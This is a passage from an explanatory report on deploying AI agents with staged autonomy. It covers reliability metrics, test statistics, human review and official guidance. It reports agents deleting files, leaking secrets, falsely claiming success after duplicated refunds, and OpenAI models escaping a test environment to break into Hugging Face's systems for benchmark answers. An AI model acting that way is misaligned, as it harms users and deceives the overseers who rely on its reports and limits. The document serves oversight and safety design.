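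Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and stored backups where neither Terraform nor the database controls them. Kaya and colleagues' database study showed how much a backup can restore, but a backup only helps if the mistake doesn't destroy it too. A nightly job at DataTalks.Club now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, so Grigorev learns the next day if a backup doesn't work.

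### Holding changes until someone accepts them

A coding agent can't follow a saga because nobody has listed the agent's steps in advance. It can instead work on a provisional version of the files, and the changes can be made permanent later.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The agent overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Among reports that covered recovery, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. Like the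 incident catalogues, these reports can't show what usually happens when an agent makes a mistake.

Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the ordinary filesystem. It has three parts:

- Staging keeps every change in a separate area. The agent sees the files as if they had changed, while the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the result. The agent can't accept its own changes.
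- Snapshots record the state after each command. The agent receives a list of what the command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot.
- Permission rules stop the agent and ask the user when it tries to open a sensitive file, since no snapshot can make a leaked password secret again.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code was given 11 routine jobs in which a command also did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, but the original files were safe until the user decided whether to keep the changes.

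On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did as well without YoloFS, succeeding 100% of the time and interrupting the user 0.4 times per task.

The hidden damage was probably easier to spot than it would be in practice because the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a project where a command legitimately changes 3,000 files, the agent and the user may both miss a harmful change. Staging also covers only files. If the agent sends a payment or deletes a cloud server during the session, discarding the staged changes won't reverse it.

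### Reading success from the system's state

An agent that hasn't noticed its mistake will report success. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with the measured damage and found that in at least 4% of the reports, the agent missed or denied it. The shop therefore shouldn't close a request just because the agent says it refunded the lamp. Code should look up the request's refunds in the payment provider's records and check that there is exactly one, for $40, to the original card.

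The count matters because an order marked "refunded" looks the same whether the customer received $40 once or twice. Trofimov and Novikov cite earlier work showing that even the scoring program of τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, accepts a duplicated refund.

Searching the agent's log for repeated calls isn't enough either. Trofimov and Novikov studied how agents recovered when a block of their code failed partway, with some of its actions already done. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries left something wrong. Searching for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because some of the harm came from actions that weren't repeats, such as deleting data or ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs came from older or small models, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but a search for repeats will miss a first-time mistake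 by any model. To catch those mistakes, the shop has to compare the result with the customer's request.

The provider's records can be out of date. When Li's agents checked the records before retrying after a lost reply, they still duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs if the records lagged and 0.8% if they were current. The shop should therefore compare its own records with the provider's again the next morning, when a delayed refund is more likely to have appeared.

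## Measuring whether the agent is reliable enough

The shop can tell whether a particular refund went right by comparing its records with the payment provider's. Before letting the agent work unattended, the shop also needs to know how often refunds go wrong and whether it can predict which ones will. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, which doesn't help predict which runs will fail.

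### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a shop's refund requests correctly. The first gets every ordinary refund right and every exchange wrong, and exchanges make up a tenth of requests. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The shop can make the first agent safe by sending exchanges to a person, but with the second it would have to check every request.

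Running each request several times reveals the difference. Researchers use two measures:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed.

If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The second agent has a p of 0.9 on every request. Its pass@8 is almost 100%, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, is only 43%. The first agent's pass^8, averaged over all requests, is still 90%.

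A high pass@k is useful in coding, where a developer can test eight attempts and keep one that works. A shop can't do this with refunds, because each attempt may pay the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for customer service. The benchmark, the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulates customers of an airline and a shop.

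Since nobody knows p in advance, they estimate pass^k from n runs of each task, of which c succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed, only 9 of the 45 possible choices of eight runs avoid the failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. Had the tenth run succeeded too, it would have been 100%. The estimate for one task is therefore very rough, but the average over many tasks with p = 0.9 comes out at about 43%.

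A related measure, outcome consistency, scores how often repeated runs of a task end the same way:

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time (p = 0.9). The agent that fails only on exchanges therefore scores 1 and the other agent scores 0.64, although they are equally accurate.

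An agent that always fails also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The top-ranked agent succeeds 74.6% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.83.

The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 0.71 instead of 0.64.

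### The Princeton study

The consistency formula comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and derived four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | What it would mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | How much outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and costs vary between runs | The same complaint gets the same decision every time |
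| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | A timeout or a typo doesn't change the decision |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is less confident about the refunds it gets wrong |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Wrong refunds are rare and small |

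They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 questions in GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules may make consistent behaviour easier.

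The overall score makes progress look slower than it was, though. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. One reason is that robustness is measured against the agent's own normal accuracy, so a poor agent that is equally poor under stress gets full marks. The separate metrics are more informative:

- Calibration improved noticeably. If an agent is well calibrated, tasks on which it reports 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time.
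- Recent models broke fewer rules. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a good reason to have code calculate the amount.
- Outcome consistency improved little, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but some still did much worse when the researchers reworded a request.
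- Discrimination, the ability to be less confident about the tasks that will fail, improved in the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, affects how many cases people have to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit patient records and state their confidence in each verdict. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

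The Princeton study has clear limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, the Princeton dashboard still covered the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May. The group has also paused adding models to its main ranking, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

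Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested more recent models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing bookings, updating insurance claims and refunding part of an order. They ran every task 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
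| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

(The last column is a simple count. For some models, the paper's own pass^20 is up to about five points higher, because it estimates the figure from each task's success rate.)

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but they would be very different to work with. Astra had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 20%. A company using Astra could find most of the tasks Astra can't do and give them to people. Kimi-K3 may well fail a task it has completed before.

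Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never failed would be consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The results in the table support their argument. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than the older GPT-5.4, yet it passed 231 tasks all 20 times, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. But the table also suggests that consistency can improve a lot from one model to the next, which the Princeton study didn't find.

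On the retail tasks alone, Kimi-K3 had the best average, at 82%. At that rate the shop would have 180 failures a day. However, those agents chose all their own steps, while the shop's workflow leaves the model only a few decisions. The shop has to measure its own system to find out how much that helps.

### A test for the refund agent

The shop should test the whole system, including its own code and policy check, using a copy of the order database and a simulated payment provider. It should reset both before each run so that one run's refund can't affect the next.

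The test requests can come from real customers, as long as someone has confirmed the right outcome for each. Some should be requests that nobody used while writing the prompt, because an agent can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues likewise choose a review policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on another.

Running each request five times, as in the Princeton study, is enough to find requests where the outcome often changes. However, a request that fails one time in 50 will usually pass all five runs.

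To test agents on reworded requests, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of real users. "My lamp arrived broken and I would like a refund" might become "lamp came smashed, refund pls". A person should read the new versions, because rewording can change the request. For example, "refund or new one pls" would also allow a replacement.

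In the Princeton study, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. In the published pseudocode, the software makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it shows the agent an error. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the test seems to have been milder than the 20% fault rate suggests.

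The pseudocode also leaves out the fault that causes the shop's double refund, where a refund goes through but the reply is lost. The shop should add this fault and count the payments afterwards.

**Changed formats.** The Princeton researchers renamed fields, rewrote dates and times, and wrapped replies in an extra layer. The shop could run similar tests by changing "2026-11-03" to "3 Nov 2026" or renaming the field "amount" to "refundAmount". These changes test the shop's code as much as the model, because a model will often understand a renamed field that makes ordinary code fail.

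After each run, code should grade the agent from the system's state, checking the refund just as it does for live requests and confirming that nothing else has changed. The agent's behaviour is a poor substitute for these checks. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of nearly 80,000 failed runs, the agent had called a tool that changes data and then finished normally. In 67%, the last tool reply didn't show an error either. About 43% of the failures included a change that the task didn't call for.

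The final state doesn't show whether the agent skipped a required step. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a τ-bench task even if it processes a return without the customer's confirmation. The shop should also check the log for required steps, such as a person's approval of refunds above $200. It can ignore harmless differences in wording, which caused most of the variation between runs in Dhage's harness experiment.

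The shop also has to allow for chance when it compares results. Suppose the agent gets 97% of requests right normally and 92% when they are reworded, which makes its robustness 92/97, or 0.95. With 100 runs of each kind, the five-point gap could easily be luck, but with 1,000 of each it almost certainly isn't. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) likewise concludes that identifying the best option takes hundreds or thousands of runs per option when success rates differ by 5 to 10 points. Comparing the same requests under both conditions helps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with paired statistical tests, which can also show which individual tasks got worse.

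### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop will accept fewer than one failure in 1,000 refunds, which is about one a day. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the q for which this probability is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than q, a clean series of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

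| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 2½ hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 month |

The shop therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs, or three days of refund traffic. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the first row to criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because such an agent could still fail a quarter of the time.

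A single failure considerably raises the number of test runs required. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on learned control policies, calculates that certifying a policy to a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For the shop's limit, the same method gives about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300 runs.

Even a good agent will often fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the shop's limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. The shop should decide beforehand how many runs to make and how many failures to allow. If the shop extends the test after every failure until the result looks acceptable, it is more likely to approve an agent that doesn't meet the limit.

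### What the calculation assumes

Undetected failures make the agent look more reliable than it is. A customer who receives an $80 refund for a $40 lamp, for example, may not complain. If the shop detects only half of its failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures show a failure rate below two in 1,000, rather than below one in 1,000. When a person corrects the agent's proposals before they take effect, the shop must count each correction as a failure. Otherwise, it will be measuring the agent and the reviewer together.

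A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong or accessible to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. On GAIA, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a task file or public websites, and they blocked this access before the final tests.

**The calculation assumes that the runs are independent.** If the shop tests 100 requests 30 times each, its 3,000 runs are not all independent. In the extreme case, where the agent always does the same thing with the same request, the 29 repeats of each request add no information. The test is then equivalent to 100 runs, and failure rates of up to 3% remain plausible. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but the 3,000 runs for this calculation should use 3,000 different requests.

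Real requests aren't fully independent either. If a batch of lamps arrives broken, 150 customers may write about the same problem, and the agent may handle all their messages correctly or make the same mistake in each.

**The measured failure rate applies only if future requests resemble the tested ones.** A sample from three days in March contains no Christmas returns and few rare requests of any kind. If one request in 500 is an exchange, 3,000 runs include about six, and six clean exchanges are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The shop should collect extra examples of rare requests and count them separately. The measured rate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they look for requests that fail instead of sending random ones.

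The calculation also treats all failures alike, counting a wrong $5 refund as much as a wrong $200 one, so the shop still needs its caps. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

### Why a change restarts the count

The 3,000 clean runs are evidence about one combination of model, prompt, tools and code. If the shop then adds a sentence to the prompt to make the emails friendlier, the model might also become quicker to accept a complaint, and nobody could tell this from the earlier runs. Small edits can matter a great deal, as they did when a reworded tool description changed how often Phi-4 called the tool.

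A newer model isn't always better at a company's own tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.7% of runs on the car insurance tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46.6%. An insurer that switched to the newer model because of its general reputation would have had many more failures.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls for companies to document every change to a prompt, model, tool, policy or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. This is manageable for the shop because code and model handle separate steps, so changing the model leaves the coded steps as they were. The shop can retest the model's steps on their own, for example by checking whether the model picks the right item and reason for each message, and then run a smaller test of the whole system.

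It doesn't have to wait three days each time either. It can save 3,000 past requests with their correct outcomes and run them in parallel on the test copy. But if it keeps adjusting the prompt until they all pass, they stop being a fair test, so it should regularly replace them with recent requests. It can also save work by making several changes at once and, where the provider allows it, staying on one exact model version.

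Error-free runs on saved requests don't show how the agent will handle new products or new kinds of complaint. After a major change, the shop should therefore give the agent less freedom until it has handled enough current requests.

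## Granting autonomy in stages

The shop can increase the agent's freedom in five stages, from tests that involve no customers to refunds that nobody reviews beforehand. Each stage needs an entry requirement and a list of events that send the agent back to an earlier stage. The numbers below are examples, and the shop should choose its own before it starts collecting results.

| Stage | What happens to a request | Evidence needed to enter | What sends the agent back a stage |
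|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The agent handles saved requests on a test copy | The policy check passes its own tests | Nothing, since this is the first stage |
| Shadow running | Staff handle the live request, and the agent's decision goes only into a log | The agent passes the saved requests, including those with lost replies | A new model, prompt or tool |
| Suggestions | Staff see the agent's proposal and enter the refund themselves | The agent was right in 98% of 1,000 live requests | Staff correct more than 3% of proposals in a week |
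| Execution after approval | Code pays once a person approves | Staff corrected fewer than 1% of 1,000 proposals | A double payment, or a payment that differs from what the person approved |
| Automatic execution within limits | Code pays refunds of up to $200 without review | 3,000 different requests with no more failures than the shop agreed to allow | Five wrong refunds in a day, or one serious near-miss |

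In shadow running, the agent has a read-only credential, so its decisions can't take effect. Someone then compares them with what staff did. When the two disagree, staff may be the ones who are wrong. If staff get 2% of requests wrong and the agent 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 3% of requests, and staff will be wrong in two thirds of those cases. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement. Shadow running can't show how a customer would have answered the agent's question, and it can't reveal a double refund because the agent makes no payments.

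In the suggestion stage, staff have to enter the refund whether they accept the proposal or change it, so accepting a bad proposal saves them little work. The proposal may still influence their decisions, which the shop can check by hiding proposals for some requests and comparing the results.

Once code starts paying approved refunds, faults in the payment code can affect customers for the first time. The automatic stage can also start small. If the agent pays 50 of 1,000 daily refunds without review and the rest still need approval, an undetected fault costs about a twentieth as much as it would if all 1,000 were automatic.

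### A separate decision for each type of action

The agent shouldn't move through these stages as a whole. Because exchanges are rare, even 3,000 successful requests are weak evidence that it can carry one out. After a few months, the shop might have reached this position:

| Action | Worst likely result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | The agent reads more than it needs | Automatic |
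| Refund up to $200 for a clear complaint | The shop loses up to $200 | Automatic, within the caps |
| Refund above $200, or an unclear complaint | A larger loss, or a more likely one | Approval |
| Exchange | Wrong goods, a needless courier and a wrong charge | Suggestions |
| Delete a customer's records | The shop can't get them back | The agent has no tool for this |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends sorting actions in a similar way, by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

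Coding tools make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the agent can read files freely and edit those inside the project, where the user can review the edits through version control. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a second model for approval. Turning the setting on also removes earlier permissions that would allow any command. Such a permission is convenient while a person watches, but it would let the most dangerous commands skip the new check. The shop should likewise review the agent's existing permissions at each promotion.

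### Promotion by people, demotion by code

A person should decide on each promotion, because someone has to judge whether the evidence covers the requests the agent will receive. Demotion should be automatic, since a fault can cost money every minute. ASD's guidance recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

The trigger has to be high enough that chance alone rarely sets it off. At the shop's limit of one failure in 1,000, the agent fails once a day on average. If failures are independent, five or more will fall on the same day about once in nine months. If the failure rate rises to five in 1,000, more than half of all days will have five or more failures, so a trigger of five would usually catch the increase within two days. However, the trigger counts only the failures that the shop detects.

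For serious failures, a single event should be enough, even if it caused no harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. If the refund agent tries to pay a card that isn't on the order and the policy check blocks it, the shop has lost nothing, but it should still find out why the agent tried.

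The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because an attacker did instruct the agent. The shop should also demote the agent after a prompt injection, since the customer loses money in both cases.

Demotion can apply to a single run. When Claude Code's second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over. After a larger incident, the shop should fix the cause, add the case to its saved tests and make the agent requalify for that stage. The US agencies' ten practices include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

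### When a review is worth its cost

Review pays when

error rate × loss per error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses the whole amount, and a review costs $2, which buys four minutes of work at $30 an hour. A perfect reviewer breaks even on refunds of $2 ÷ 0.01 = $200. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors breaks even at $2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7), or about $286. The threshold depends heavily on the error rate:

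| Error rate | Break-even refund, perfect reviewer | Break-even refund, reviewer who catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $29 |
| 1% | $200 | $286 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,857 |

At a 1% error rate, reviewing all 1,000 daily refunds would cost $2,000 and take 67 hours of work. With an average refund of $40, it would prevent only $280 in losses if reviewers catch 70% of errors. But the error rate varies by type of request. If the agent gets 20% of unclear complaints wrong, reviewing a $40 refund for one prevents an average loss of $5.60, well above the $2 cost of the review. This is why the shop's workflow sends unclear complaints to a person whatever the amount.

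The shop doesn't know the agent's error rate until people have checked enough of its work, which is a reason to keep the approval stage for ordinary refunds even though skipping it seems better by the formula. Reviewing 3,000 proposals costs about $6,000, and the main benefit is learning the error rate.

Reviewers also refuse some correct refunds. If they refuse 1% of them, and each refusal costs the shop $30 in complaints and lost business, the average review costs about 30 cents more. That raises the break-even point for the 70% reviewer from $286 to about $328.

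### Why rare, severe losses need a fixed rule

Suppose the agent had a tool that could wipe the shop's customer database, and that each request had a one in ten million chance of causing this $10 million loss. The average loss would be $1 per request, so by the formula a $2 review wouldn't be worth its cost.

But nobody could know that the chance was so small. Showing it at 95% confidence would take about 30 million clean runs, or 82 years of the shop's requests. After 3,000 clean runs, a chance of one in 1,000 is still plausible, and the average loss would then be $10,000 per request. Since the average loss could be $1 or $10,000, calculating it can't guide the decision.

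Even if the shop knew the exact chance of losing its database on each request, the average loss would be a poor guide. At 365,000 requests a year, the shop would have about a 3.6% chance of losing the database each year. The first such loss would put it out of business, whereas a large insurer could spread the loss over many customers and years.

Such actions therefore need a fixed rule that applies however good the agent's record is. ASD's guidance calls for human approval before any high-impact action, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. If the agent doesn't need the action, removing the tool is better, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors still misses 30%.

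### What makes an approval real

An approval protects the shop only if the reviewer could realistically have refused, so the reviewer has to see the exact action and its effects. At DataTalks.Club, a screen that named the production database would have given Grigorev a reason to stop the destroy command. For a large refund, the screen should show the amount, the card, what the customer paid and what the shop has already refunded, all from the order database rather than the agent's summary. The system must then carry out exactly what the screen showed, and the approval no longer counts if the amount changes afterwards.

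Reviewers should be able to refuse a proposed refund with one click, which sends the case to a colleague who has time for it. If approving takes one click but refusing means writing an explanation and handling the case by hand, a tired reviewer will approve doubtful refunds.

The system also shouldn't send the reviewer too many requests. If 70 refunds a day are large or unclear, reviewing just those takes less than five hours. A reviewer who had to check all 1,000 would see about 99 correct refunds for every wrong one and would soon expect each new one to be correct.

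The shop can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing in proposals it knows are wrong, with code that blocks the payment if someone approves one. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 such proposals, the true share is probably between 60% and 80%. Singapore's IMDA, which published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, partly because of automation bias. According to Computer Weekly, the regulator warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well in the past, so reviewers may become less careful just as the agent qualifies for more autonomy.

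### How people oversee agents in practice

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests, the figure Parkinson and colleagues also cite, and that many stop paying close attention over time. Measuring how careless users are would require knowing how many of the bad requests they refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still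 oversee the agent, but now do it by watching and stepping in rather than by approving each action.

The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the study didn't measure how many mistakes the interruptions prevented. Users who have approved everything in advance can also stop a mistake only by interrupting, so some rise in interruptions is to be expected.

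Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers supervised their agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. They rarely monitored live, and most never read the agent's reasoning as it worked. One reason may be that they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

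They relied mostly on reviewing the result, and took four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Others were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so the study shows that these habits exist but is weaker evidence of how common they are.

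A refund reviewer could easily fall into the same habits, for example by reading the agent's summary without opening the order. Watching the agent and interrupting it wouldn't help much either, because a payment takes about a second. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and compare it before release.

The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If so few actions are irreversible, a company can have a person approve nearly all of those few. Anthropic argues against laws that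 would require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The refund figures also support not requiring approval for every action, as long as large refunds and irreversible actions still need it.

### Published levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user. In the shop, the user would be a member of staff:

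| User's role | What the agent does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Staff handle the request and ask for a summary of the order |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Staff settle the refund while the agent drafts the email |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | The agent plans an exchange and asks which lamps to offer |
| Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before important actions | The agent pays small refunds and asks about large ones |
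| Observer | Works alone, and people can only watch or switch it off | The agent pays every refund |

Developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capabilities. A very capable agent might need approval for every step, while a weak one might run unattended if it only does arithmetic. An agent's level of autonomy therefore doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

The levels also differ from the shop's stages. Offline tests and shadow running match no level because they are ways to gather evidence, while the levels describe how staff work with the agent. The shop's last stage corresponds to the approver level, since large refunds still go to a person. The shop has no reason to move to the observer level, where Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

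They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. The renewal requirement matches the shop's rule that a new prompt restarts the count of clean runs.

To find an agent's level, they suggest starting with no human help and adding help until the agent succeeds often enough. This is the reverse of a rollout, which starts with the most human involvement and reduces it. The shop could safely try this on its test copy to learn which requests the agent can't handle without help. But success with an approver's help shouldn't count for much if the test approver is more attentive than a real one would be.

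### Current official guidance

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on careful adoption on 1 May, on behalf of agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks, increasing access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role or roll it back. It gives no error rates or numbers of runs, so each company has to set its own. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's framework also calls for gradual deployment based on risk, with alert thresholds and failsafes.

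Early in 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked companies about human supervision, escalation and monitoring of agents, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. In October, it published the practices on incidents and continued its series on agents' identity and authorisation with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The identity work matters for a staged rollout because a system can give two agents different authority only if it can tell them apart. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

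### Whether a good record carries over

The main objection to this approach is that past success may not carry over to new conditions. New products and Christmas returns change the conditions, and so does promoting the agent. Once refunds of up to $200 need no review, dishonest customers may discover this and claim $190 repeatedly. Results from the approval stage can't show how often that will happen, because the automatic payments that attract these customers haven't started yet.

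More capable agents may also act in ways that their earlier record gave no reason to expect. In July 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models were supposed to solve a cybersecurity benchmark. The models left their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally apply, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. ASD advised increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

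The shop can reduce this problem by continuing to check refunds after promotion. Suppose staff review a random 20 automatic refunds a day, at a cost of $40. If the agent starts getting 5% of refunds wrong, and reviewers recognise every error they see, they have a 64% chance of finding one on the first day. If only 0.5% are wrong, finding one takes about ten days on average. Random checks are nearly useless against very rare failures, so the caps and fixed rules have to stay however long the agent has worked well.

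Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. The cost of reviews appears in every monthly budget, but the losses they prevent are invisible. Companies that sell agents also benefit when customers give the agents more freedom. Anthropic says that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. Anthropic's evidence includes an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but with only a 50% success rate. That rate may be good enough for drafts that someone will check, but not for paying refunds.

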